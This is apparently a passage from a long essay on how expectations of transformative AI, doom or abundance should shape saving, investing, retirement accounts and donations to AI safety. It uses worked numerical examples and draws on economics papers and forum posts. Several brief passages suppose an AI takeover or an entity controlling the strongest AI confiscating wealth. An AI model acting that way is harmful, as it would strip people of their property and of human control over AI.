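Maresca calls the 80% savings rate extreme and suggests that varied beliefs, limits on borrowing or gradual automation would lower it. The model also leaves out the risk of AI catastrophe and assumes a fixed number of AI workers, so one household can gain AI labour only if another loses it. Above all, it assumes a value for λ. Musk expects λ to be close to 0, and Laine expects it to be well above 0. Maresca gives reasons to think it is at least 1 but has no data on it.

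### Fast growth and low interest

Maresca has since shown that faster growth need not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* quotes the summary of a later paper, in which AI automates most human labour and households differ from one another. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on risk-free savings falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares earn on average over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. A likely reason is that people who fear losing out want safe savings enough to accept almost no interest.

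For the woman in the example, a dollar saved without risk would then still be a dollar in every world. With γ = 2, ordinary continuity would contribute 0.6 units to its value and displacement 0.4, for a total of 1, the same as a dollar spent today. With returns that low, saving is worthwhile for her only if she takes some risk.

Other economists expect a smaller change. Wachter and Wachter assume risk aversion of 3 and long-run growth that averages about 7% a year but is very uncertain. Under those assumptions, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about 3 points. This also suggests that safe savings would gain little from a boom.

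Bond prices offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi found that interest rates on long-term US bonds fell after a typical major AI release in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. In Maresca's later model, rates could also fall because investors expected more growth and feared being left out of it. That possibility weakens Chow and colleagues' argument that low interest rates show markets don't expect transformative AI soon.

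### Savings that pay when wages stop

What a person invests in can matter as much as how much she saves, if some investments would do well in the same world in which she lost her job. Gleave invests with this in mind. Dagens PS reports that his holdings include CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix. He says that if AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money on them but will have many years of wages to make up the loss.

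This can make sense under the same test. Suppose one fund pays ×2 in ordinary continuity and ×5 in displacement, as before, and a second pays ×1 and ×10. Both pay ×10 in abundance. The second fund's average payout is slightly lower, 4.6 against 4.7. But with γ = 2, the first dollar she puts into it is worth 4.6 units of wellbeing, compared with 3.2 for the other fund, because the second fund pays more when she is poorest.

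If many investors thought this way, they would bid up the price of such shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) offers this as a reason AI shares are so expensive. Its model treats them as insurance against a singularity (a sudden explosion of AI-driven growth) that reduces investors' consumption. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest in a loop that tested and revised the draft. The paper is best seen as an illustration of an idea.

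The model also allows for this insurance to fail, because investors in it can't trade private AI capital. The companies that gain most might not be on the stock market. AI companies could also compete away one another's profits while still putting people out of work. And in the slump Schrager described, where the data centres don't pay for themselves, AI shares could collapse just as their owners were losing their jobs.

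### Confiscation and redistribution

People could also lose their savings after a boom because somebody takes them. The forum post *Keeping capital is the challenge* considers a future in which AI upends people's economic relations with the state, companies and one another, but doesn't try to kill them on a large scale. It argues that people deciding how to invest now should account for the possibility of completely losing control of their investments. A government might nationalise the AI companies, for example, or whoever controlled the strongest AI might reward loyalty and ignore old claims to wealth.

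A chance of confiscation lowers the expected return. In the example with γ = 2, displacement adds 2.0 units to the value of a saved dollar. If there were a 50% chance of losing everything in that world, displacement would add only 1.0, and the total would fall from 3.2 to 2.2. The dollar would still be worth more than if an ordinary future were certain, unless the chance of confiscation reached 60%.

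Redistribution has a larger effect, because it also reduces the need for savings. If the state paid her enough to keep her spending at its present level, the score for displacement would fall from 20 to 5. If it funded this by taking half of everyone's savings, the score would be 2.5. In Chen's model, the argument for such payments becomes compelling once growth is fast enough to overwhelm the economic damage done by the taxes. Laine worries that governments will have less and less reason to listen to such arguments.

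Many governments reduce benefits for people who have savings. If payments after a boom worked that way, modest savings might only replace money that the state would otherwise have paid, and a saved dollar would add nothing until a person had more than the limit for receiving payments.

Payments might also come too late for some people. One user who replied to Musk's October post objected that abundance would not arrive peacefully or evenly, and would destroy livelihoods along the way. So displacement could come first and abundance later. Suppose a woman is certain that everyone will be rich in fifteen years, but thinks there is a 50% chance that she will first have to live for five years on half of what she spends now. With γ = 2, a dollar saved for those years is worth 2 units to her even if it earns no return, which is as much as it would be worth to someone who expected an ordinary future.

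## How conditioning on survival gives ordinary worlds more weight

The woman who gave 60% to ordinary continuity, 30% to shared abundance and 10% to displacement had already excluded doom, so her figures added up to 100%. Most people start instead with views on how fast AI will improve and how dangerous fast progress would be, and they have to work out from these what the surviving worlds look like. Someone who excludes doom but leaves the rest of her forecast unchanged will usually overestimate AI progress in the worlds she is planning for.

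### Survival as evidence

Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy before he retires and a 50% chance that progress will be slow, leaving a world much like today's. He thinks fast progress would bring doom 60% of the time and slow progress never would. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 are ordinary, 30 end in doom, and 20 have fast progress that people survive. So 50 of the 70 futures that people survive are ordinary, or about 71%.

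This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(ordinary | survival) = P(ordinary) × P(survival | ordinary) / P(survival) = 0.5 × 1 / 0.7 = 71%

The vertical bar means "given". The evidence here is the man's survival, which he is only imagining. He needs the formula now, to decide what to prepare for. If he is alive in thirty years, he won't need it, because he will be able to see how AI turned out.

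The calculation is quicker with odds. If d is the chance of doom given fast progress, and slow progress is safe, conditioning on survival multiplies the odds of an ordinary world by 1/(1 − d). That is a factor of 2.5 when d is 60% and 5 when d is 80%. If a woman is 95% sure of fast progress and puts d at 80%, her odds of an ordinary world are 1 to 19 before conditioning on survival and 5 to 19 after, which is a probability of about 21%.

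| Chance of fast progress | Doom if progress is fast | Chance of survival | Ordinary worlds at the start | Ordinary worlds among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| 95% | 20% | 81% | 5% | 6% |
| 95% | 80% | 24% | 5% | 21% |
| 95% | 99% | 6% | 5% | 84% |

In the bottom row, a person who is nearly sure that fast AI is coming and that it would kill everyone should plan for survival mostly as if fast AI won't come. This applies to Roman Yampolskiy, who sees no good long-term outcome if people build general superintelligence. He presumably lives to retire mostly in worlds where nobody built it, and ordinary retirement savings suit those worlds well.

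If someone gives the ordinary world zero probability, its probability stays zero under Bayes' rule after conditioning on survival. In the more optimistic version of Growiec and Prettner's decision tree, transformative AI is certain to arrive. Conditioning on survival raises the share of worlds where people stay in charge from 70% to nearly 90%, but all of those worlds still have transformative AI.

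The revised figures are also easy to misuse. The man should use 71% to choose between two things to do with money he has already decided to save. When he decides how much to save, he should use the original 50%, because an ordinary retirement is no likelier today than before. The woman would make a bigger mistake if she used her revised figure to decide how much to save. If a saved dollar were worth 2 units in an ordinary world and nothing elsewhere, it would be worth 0.1 units to her today, but she would get 0.42 with the revised figure.

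Multiplying everything by the overall chance of survival is also wrong. In the earlier example with γ = 2, a saved dollar was worth 3.2 units, mostly because of displacement. Suppose the woman in that example had left doom out of her estimates, and 60% of her abundance and displacement futures would actually end in it. Her chance of survival would be 76%, and 76% of 3.2 is 2.4. The correct figure is 2.0, because the danger falls only on the fast-AI worlds, which supplied most of the value.

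### When survival depends on AI

Conditioning on survival gives ordinary worlds less weight for people who think successful AI would save humanity from other dangers. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 50% chance and thinks it would bring doom 20% of the time, and otherwise produce AI systems that protect people from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Slow progress would leave those dangers in place, with a 3% chance of doom each year, or about 60% over thirty years. Out of 100 futures, 40 have fast AI and survivors, and 20 are ordinary with survivors. Conditioning on survival therefore lowers the ordinary world's share from 50% to 33%.

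The effect depends on how much the two kinds of world differ in danger. If both were equally dangerous, a saver could learn nothing from survival about which one to expect. At odds of doom as low as those on Metaculus, neither adjustment would change anyone's plans.

A person's own lifespan can have the same effect. A 70-year-old who saves money for age 110 will probably live to spend it only if medicine improves enormously, and AI may be the most likely way for that to happen in forty years. She should therefore expect a good deal of AI in the worlds where she spends the money, even if she expects little of it overall.

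### Where the danger falls

The same total risk of doom can leave a choice of investments unchanged or reverse it. Suppose a dollar saved in a broad fund adds 2 units of wellbeing in an ordinary world and 1 unit in a surviving world with fast AI. A dollar saved in an AI fund adds 1 unit in the ordinary world and 2.5 units in the fast one. The man gives ordinary and fast AI progress a 50% chance each.

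| Danger | Ordinary, with survivors | Fast AI, with survivors | Broad fund | AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 30% in either world | 35% | 35% | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| 60% with fast AI, none without | 50% | 20% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The overall chance of doom is 30% in both of the lower rows. When the danger is the same in every world, it reduces the value of both funds by 30%, and the AI fund is still better. When only the fast-AI worlds are in danger, the broad fund is better. The three conditions for ignoring doom can all hold in the bottom row, so the man may still condition on survival, provided he also lowers the odds of fast progress.

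The AI fund is the better choice unless at least 60% of surviving worlds are ordinary. For the man, that requires a chance of doom given fast progress of at least a third. For the woman, who is 95% sure of fast progress, it requires about 96%. She puts that chance at 80%, so she should still prefer the AI fund, even though conditioning on survival quadruples the ordinary world's weight.

Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how their lawyers would word the risk that "we might cause the end of civilization". In that event, a buyer would lose everything else she owned too. The risk is a reason to prefer other shares only because it removes many of the worlds in which AI companies would have done best.

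### Barro's two kinds of disaster

Economists had analysed dangers common to all assets before they applied the analysis to AI. In *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, Barro (2005) tried to explain why shares have earned so much more than government bills. Building on earlier work by the economist Thomas Rietz, he argued that investors fear rare disasters. He considered two kinds. In the first, output falls sharply but people keep their property and life goes on, as in the Great Depression. The second is the end of the world, and his examples are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision.

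A 1% yearly chance that output halves makes people want to save more, especially in safe assets, because an extra dollar would be so valuable after the fall. With γ = 3, it lowers the safe interest rate in the model from 9.3% to 2.6%. By contrast, a 1% yearly chance that the world ends makes people want to save less, in any form. It raises the returns on shares and safe assets by one percentage point each, so the gap between them doesn't change. Barro explains that both assets are equally useless once the world has ended.

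In this model, the end of the world has the same effect as extra impatience, as the yearly risk did in the growth rule. Adding that 1% yearly chance to the risk of a depression lowers the price of shares from 24.7 times earnings to 19.6. But it gives investors no reason to swap one asset for another, because the world is equally likely to end whether or not the economy is booming.

Critics of Rietz's theory objected that interest rates should have moved with the fear of nuclear war, for example around the Cuban missile crisis, but hadn't. Barro replied that they were confusing the two kinds of disaster. A higher chance of a war that halved output would push the safe rate down, while a higher chance of one that ended the world would push it up, so nobody can say in advance which way the rate should move. For equal changes in probability, the downward effect is about seven times as strong.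 American bond yields fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Growing fear of extinction would have raised yields in this model, so if fear explains the fall, it was more likely fear of a disaster that leaves people alive but poorer.

The model also treats a complete loss of property rights like the end of the world, since either would wipe out savings in every form. A saver can therefore use it for takeovers that destroy the value of money without killing anyone. The effect on prices is proportional to the expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a 2% chance of losing half.

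The published version, Barro (2006), *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, no longer includes the end of the world as a separate disaster. The letter q, which had stood for the chance of the world ending, now stands for the chance that government bills partly default when a disaster strikes. Nuclear conflict is now one item in a list of possible economic disasters. In a discussion of interest rates, Barro adds that defaults would be highly probable after a nuclear conflict, "especially if it led to the end of the world!" Shares never default in this version, though he concedes in a footnote that nuclear war would threaten them too.

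Its historical figures are still useful for anyone who expects a catastrophe short of extinction. During the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation in the countries with data, while bills gained 7.5%. During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0%, mostly because of inflation. Bills thus protected savers in the Depression but not in a war that also damaged governments and currencies. An AI takeover that left people alive might resemble the war more than the Depression, and bills would then protect savers poorly.

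### Chen's model of AI shares

In Chen's model of AI shares as insurance, extinction can happen only if there is a singularity, which is also when AI shares would pay most. The model's typical household owns shares and has a γ of 4. Each year there is a small chance, p, of a singularity, which kills everyone with probability ξ (xi). If people survive it, total consumption rises by half but the household's portion of it halves, so the household spends 25% less than before. AI agents wrote the body of the paper from a page-and-a-half outline, and Chen corrected a handful of errors by hand.

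AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% afterwards. Because the total has also grown, their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times. Apart from impatience and ordinary growth, the value that investors put on next year's dividend depends on

(1 − p) + p × (1 − ξ) × M × Γ

Γ (capital gamma) is the growth in the company's dividends after a singularity, either 3.2 or 1.2. M is how much more an extra dollar is worth to the household once it has become poorer, which is 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. The term (1 − ξ) is the chance that anyone is alive to collect the dividend.

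The paper's Proposition 2 follows from that term. AI companies pay out much more than other companies only after a singularity that people survive, so a higher ξ shrinks the gap between the two groups' share prices. The table gives share prices per dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity (p) | Extinction if it comes (ξ) | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
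| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

When p is 1%, raising ξ from 0 to 20% lowers the price of AI shares by 23% and of other shares by 10%. This is partly the effect that Barro described, because the 0.2% annual chance of extinction makes every share less attractive. The rest follows from Bayes' rule, because the chance of a singularity in a year that people survive falls from 1% to 0.8%, and AI shares lose more from that than others do.

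These dangers are small by the standards of people who worry about AI. Even in the bottom row, the chance of extinction over thirty years is only about 6%. If ξ is 60%, as in the man's forecast, the same formulas give a price of about 12.9 for AI shares and 10.0 for the others, so AI shares still cost nearly 30% more.

Extinction risk has to be high to cancel the value of AI shares as insurance. If the household survives a singularity, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. The chance of extinction in a singularity would therefore have to reach 68% before a dollar promised in that event was worth no more than a dollar times the probability of a singularity. This supports Adam Gleave, who holds AI shares as insurance against losing his wages and thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Someone who shares Nate Soares's higher estimate of the risk would have much less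 reason to hold them, unless they thought most of the danger came from something other than a sudden AI boom.

In the preface, Chen criticises the agents for setting consumption to zero once everyone is dead, and notes that leaving it undefined is cleaner. With a γ of 4, a living person with zero consumption has infinitely low utility, so the agents' approach, taken literally, would make even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweigh every other consideration. If consumption is undefined because there is no consumer, extinction drops out of the saver's calculation, much as people who plan only for survival say it should.

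The prices in the table are unaffected, because the agents already gave a share no payoff after extinction. The treatment of extinction matters more when the household decides whether to block AI development. For that decision, the agents gave extinction a utility of zero, but their formula gives every living person a utility below zero, so extinction ranks above being alive with any amount of wealth. According to Chen, Proposition 3, which covers this decision, is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk.

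### Retirement accounts and the ordinary world

Jeff Kaufman applies the same idea to retirement accounts. He was answering people who save but avoid these accounts because they expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone before they retire. In either case, they would lose little by having used one. If the world carried on roughly as it is, they would need the money, and the tax advantages would help. Kaufman began to model the choice but left the model out because it became too complicated and people's assumptions varied so much.

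As a simple example, suppose a woman puts $10,000 of taxed income into an American Roth account, where it triples to $30,000. If she withdraws it after age 59½, she keeps all of it. In an ordinary investment account, a 15% tax on the $20,000 of growth would leave her with $27,000. If she empties the Roth account early, she pays a 10% penalty and, say, 24% income tax on the growth, and keeps $23,200.

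So the Roth account leaves her $3,000 better off if she waits and $3,800 worse off if she empties it early. It is the better choice if she expects to wait in more than 56% of the futures in which she uses the money at all. The risk is smaller than that suggests because she could usually take out just the $10,000 she paid in at no cost, whereas raising $10,000 from the ordinary account would cost her about $1,100 in tax.

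Neither sudden doom nor a boom that makes everyone rich counts against the Roth account in this comparison. Suppose that in one out of ten fast-AI futures a person would have to empty the account early, after a warning of catastrophe or the loss of a job. Out of 100 futures, the man who gives fast progress a 50% chance then expects 5 in which he empties the account early and 50 ordinary ones, so he should use the Roth account. The woman who is 95% sure of fast progress expects 9.5 early withdrawals and only 5 ordinary futures. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, she should keep most of her savings accessible. Kaufman's claim that the accounts usually make sense even for unusual optimists and pessimists is right for the man but doubtful for the woman.

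Kaufman also points out that American rules protect retirement savings in ways that would help someone who lost her livelihood. If she goes bankrupt, creditors generally can't take the first $1.5 million or so, and most means tests for state benefits don't count retirement savings. If AI displaced many workers, money in a retirement account could therefore be worth more to her than ordinary savings, provided governments kept the present rules.

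Locking money away still has a cost for people who expect doom or fast AI soon. A 41-year-old commenter objected that someone who bought AI shares early might have an account that is almost entirely investment gains. At the top American tax rates, a dollar outside the account would be worth 44% more than one inside it if the owner needed the money before 59½. The commenter kept some money in Roth accounts as insurance against a collapse in AI progress, but preferred accounts funded from untaxed income. Savers can move money from those accounts into a Roth account and pay the income tax. After five years, they can withdraw the amount they moved without a penalty, so this works only for people who foresee the need that far ahead.

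Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, expected in early 2024 to need the money within three years, and planned to give large parts of it away before AI transformed the world. Someone else asked whether there were important uses for the money in those years. The lock doesn't matter to a person who would leave the money untouched until the end anyway, but someone who wants to spend it on a trip or a cause has to either pay the tax and the penalty or give up the plan.

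The 41-year-old suggested that the share of savings in a Roth account shouldn't be much larger than the chance of being alive after 59½ and still caring about the money. For the woman who is 95% sure of fast progress, that would be about 5% if she would be alive and care about the money only in an ordinary world. The rule is too strict because it treats the risk of a sudden catastrophe as a reason to keep money accessible, even though she couldn't spend the money in either account if one came without warning.

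## When spending now could change the odds

A saver can ignore doom only if her choice doesn't change the odds of it. On the forum where Alice and Bob made their deal over the vacation home, one reader objected that if the Earth had a 50% chance of exploding tomorrow, Alice wouldn't spend her million dollars on a party. She would probably spend it trying to stop the explosion, and even a modest reduction in the risk could make the deal a good one. Another reader replied that a million dollars very rarely makes a detectable difference to a global problem, and that a day is too short even to assemble a team of researchers. The first reader answered that anyone who is 50% sure of an explosion tomorrow must know something specific about its cause, and that people who fail to make a difference with a million dollars often lack such knowledge.

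Someone who fears AI in general knows much less than Alice would about where to direct the money. But they have years to spend it, and other people are already working on the problem.

### The value of a gift

In the formula E + S × V + (1 − S) × D, a gift to reduce the danger lowers E or V a little, because the giver has less to spend, and raises S. If D is zero, the gain is

value of the gift = change in S × everything that survival is worth to the giver

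Suppose a woman is thinking of giving $10,000 to reduce the risk of extinction. To compare that with her life, she needs a dollar value for it. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will typically pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they value a life at $10 million, the figure the US government generally uses, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). At that value, the gift is worth making for purely selfish reasons if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million, and that lowers the requirement to 0.07 points.

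The required cut in risk is even smaller if she would otherwise have saved the money. If S is 50%, she has only a 50% chance of ever using those savings, so giving them away costs her $5,000 on average, and a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough.

Someone who counts all 8 billion lives equally, at $10 million each, would find $10,000 worth spending if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 trillion, or by 1 in 11 trillion at the official value of a life. That threshold is too low, because she could give the money to another charity. The most effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so her $10,000 could save two people. To save more lives than that on average, it has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 4 billion.

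### What $10,000 might buy

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a forum post with a calculator for people choosing a career, names this as its least certain input. Two other forum posts make guesses that a donor can convert into dollars. If employing a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about two and a half weeks.

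*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has a median case in which 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5 percentage points. In its deliberately low case, 10,000 researchers working for twenty years have a 1% chance of cutting it by 1 point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a career's effect in microdooms, or millionths of existential risk. It assumes that each new researcher adds less than the last, and estimates that one more career averts 49 microdooms when 350 people work in the field. With 2,500 people, the same formula gives about 7. The table assumes a ten-year career.

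| Estimate | Cut in risk from $10,000 | Value to a selfish giver | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 1 in 40 billion | under 1 cent | 0.2 |
| Microdoom formula, 2,500 people | 1 in 29 million | $0.35 | 280 |
| Median case | 1 in 10 million | $1 | 800 |

In the median case, a selfish giver pays $10,000 for a dollar's worth of safety. Better estimates are unlikely to make the donation worthwhile for her. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in total this year, with some double counting. Even if that money eliminated a 50% risk of extinction, the average $10,000 would cut the risk by less than 3 in a million, and she needs a cut of 1,000 in a million for the donation to be worthwhile. So for someone who cares only about herself, the assumption that her choice doesn't affect S is close enough to true.

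A little generosity would change the answer. In the median case, the gift is worth making if she values each stranger's life at one 800,000th of her own. In the low case, an impartial giver would do about ten times as much good by giving to a global health charity instead.

All three estimates also assume that the money helps. One reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought that anyone who works on AI will have a large effect, and that the hard part is making it a good one. If a gift has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 45% chance of raising it by as much, its average benefit falls from 800 lives to 80.

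### Paying together

Paying to reduce the risk makes much more sense for a self-interested person if everybody pays. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. In most versions of his model, a country should spend at least 1% of its output on reducing the risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that would be roughly $290 billion a year.

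An American might gladly pay her share of that sum if the other 340 million paid theirs, but have no selfish reason to pay it if they didn't. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) notes that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending, and suggests national governments as a natural choice.

A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk Jones had assumed each dollar removes. The reader noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. His calculation shows that safety would be worth a great deal of money if spending could buy it.

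### Giving before AI arrives

Many donors who expect AI to transform the world soon want to give before it does. They argue that afterwards either everyone will be dead or the worst danger will have passed, and in both cases money will buy much less safety than it does today.

Jeff Kaufman, who in 2024 recommended retirement accounts to people with short timelines, has since acted on this argument. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) reports that he and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, and drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. Like others who expect AI to bring either catastrophe or plenty, he thinks savings would improve his life only if AI turns out not to be a big deal, which he considers increasingly unlikely. He now plans to stop paying into his retirement accounts too.

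Kaufman's own forecast for 2028 fits that view poorly. He gives about 10% to very bad outcomes, 10% to very good ones and 35% to "weird" worlds in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good, though he asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Displacement would fall among the weird worlds, where savings could matter a great deal. Kaufman can afford to take the chance because he would have rent from tenants and about $1 million left after paying off his house.

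*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, argues that a dollar given now is worth more than a dollar given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and make plans. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

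### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. By then donors might have seen their investments grow 10-fold to 100-fold, and could hire AI systems instead of searching for scarce people.

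A donor can test this with three numbers. R is how many times her money grows, q is the chance that she can still do some good with it by then, and e is how much good a dollar does then compared with now. Waiting is better if

R × q × e > 1

If R is 10 and q is 80%, waiting is better as long as a dollar spent later does more than an eighth as much good as one spent today.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that it would do far less. Many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If she waited until it grew to $10 billion, she might be adding to a trillion dollars a year. If her impact depends only on her share of the total, waiting would cut it by a factor of about fifty. That assumption is too strong, since it implies that a trillion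 dollars a year would do no more good than two billion, but the argument is still a good reason to expect e to be low. The post recommends that large donors give away 30–50% of their money before the end of 2029, compared with the 5% that MacAskill suggested in a draft.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected more bluntly that by then people will be dead, will have already lost, or will be winning and have plenty of money. He doesn't object to people saving for their own use. Another commenter defended MacAskill, who thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. On that view, a donor who waits could still do a lot of good by steering towards the best of them.

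Forethought concedes in its summary that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. If a small donor earns 5% a year for three years and q is 80%, a dollar given later would have to do about 8% more good than one given today to justify waiting. At 50% a year, it would need to do only 37% as much. A reader of Dickens's model for spreading out gifts thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50–100% a year from funds that bet on AI, because such funds had recently earned that much. The reply was that if everyone can see a fund's past returns, prices probably already reflect them, and that shares that have soared for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

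### Is money what the work lacks?

A gift can't reduce the risk if it only adds to a pile of unspent money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within a few years, but that very few people can judge where it should go. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $10,000 for every forty minutes of work.

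One commenter doubted this and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million well. The reply was that even good organisations can be short of money because they want more than one funder, because Coefficient Giving has better uses for its next dollar, or because its staff haven't had time to reassess them.

So $10,000 can still help if the giver knows of something that the large funders have missed or can't support. American private foundations may not fund election campaigns, for example, but individuals can. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that influence on campaigns depends largely on the number of donors, so many small donors can achieve more than a few rich ones. Kaufman has lately prioritized political donations.

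### Savings as a reserve

If the work needs people more than money, a person may do more good by saving enough to leave her job and join it. *Earning to Save (Give 1%, Save 10%)* argues for this, noting that people often need time off to learn a skill or start a project. It describes a hedge fund employee who gave away all his money, then quit to start a charity and had to ask other donors to pay for it, though the author couldn't find a source for the story.

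Suppose a woman who lives on $40,000 a year has $30,000, enough for nine months. A commenter on *Notes on not taking the GWWC pledge yet* gives 6–12 months as the usual advice for an emergency fund. In the median case above, giving away the $30,000 would cut the risk by about 3 in 10 million. If keeping it made her 10 percentage points more likely to spend five years on safety research, keeping it would cut the risk by 1 in a million on average, and she would still have the money if she never changed jobs. Keeping the money is better if doing so raises her chance of switching to safety research by more than 3 percentage points. This assumes that she would be as good as the average researcher and wouldn't take a job that someone equally good would have filled.

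Many people who build a reserve never use it. They can give it away later, but if AI arrives first, they will have kept the money from the work when it would have helped most. Personal savings are also less necessary now that funders pay people to make the change. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations $200,000 or more to start. A reserve still lets someone begin without waiting for a funder's decision, and it saves grantmakers' scarce time.

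### Keeping some for an unequal future

A person might also keep money in case AI makes the world very unequal. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future in which only a small elite has access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. People who could afford that advice might live much longer than everyone else.

But savings would make a difference only if they could cover the price. AI systems are cheap to copy, so competition might make such advice nearly free. Or the systems' owners might keep it for themselves or charge more than a retired teacher could pay. Kaufman thinks the largest risk to his plan is a future in which people survive but life is quite bad, and he doubts that moderately higher savings would help much there.

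The same money could instead support campaigns for laws that spread the gains from AI. One person's $10,000 would change the odds of such laws about as little as it changes the odds of extinction, but in the bank it would certainly make her richer if she lost her wages. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of displacement and γ = 2, the first saved dollar was worth 3.2 times as much to the saver as a dollar spent today. Someone with few savings therefore gives up a lot of security by donating them, much more than Kaufman does. One reader with far smaller savings wrote that Kaufman's post had caused "slight anxiety" and wondered whether to build a more solid retirement plan before giving more.

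## What people do when they expect the end

If people weigh a catastrophe by its probability, we would expect those who fear it most to save least. If they plan only for the case where the world survives, their fears should make no difference to how much they save. The forum commenter who told the story of Alice and the exploding Earth doubted that people respond to doomsday by spending lavishly, and suggested looking at religious movements that had set a date for the end. Four economists had run an experiment on one such movement in 2011.

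### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, leave everyone else to five months of horror, and destroy the world on October 21. Camping's followers said that money would be useless after May 21, whether they went to heaven or stayed on earth, which gave them no reason to save past that date.

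In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers sincerely believed his prediction. On two Sundays shortly before the date, they set up a table outside his Bible study and showed each participant fifty amounts from $1 to $500. Participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers then drew one of the fifty at random. Participants who had circled it got a check for that amount, dated four weeks ahead, and the rest got a $5 check they could cash immediately. Participants' answers couldn't affect which amount was drawn, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

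For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to 29 members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but hold that nobody can know the date. They behaved much like subjects in ordinary laboratory studies. The typical Adventist would wait four weeks for $7, and the average amount they required was about $20. Of the 23 Camping followers in the analysis, 22 wanted at least $500 to wait, and the other wanted $200.

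Suppose a woman would need $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now, like the typical Adventist, if she were sure the world would carry on. If she weighs the odds, she should ask for $7 divided by the chance that the prophecy is wrong, but if she plans only for survival, she should accept $7 whatever the odds.

| Chance that the prophecy is right | Smallest sum she should accept, weighing the odds | Smallest sum, planning only for survival |
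|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7 | $7 |
| 50% | $14 | $7 |
| 90% | $70 | $7 |
| 98.6% | $500 | $7 |

From this calculation, Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. A follower with even slight doubts who planned only for survival would have taken the later money. The followers had time to enjoy the $5, which was enough to buy lunch, whereas Alice could hardly have enjoyed a million dollars in a day.

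However, nearly all the followers said they were completely certain. Planning for survival doesn't apply to someone who thinks survival is impossible, so their choices don't show which rule they would have followed if they had been in doubt. Hardly anyone in either group gave the prophecy an intermediate probability, such as the 10% to 70% that many AI researchers give to doom. Even if some had, the two rules differ by only $7 at a 50% chance, which would be easy to miss in a sample this small.

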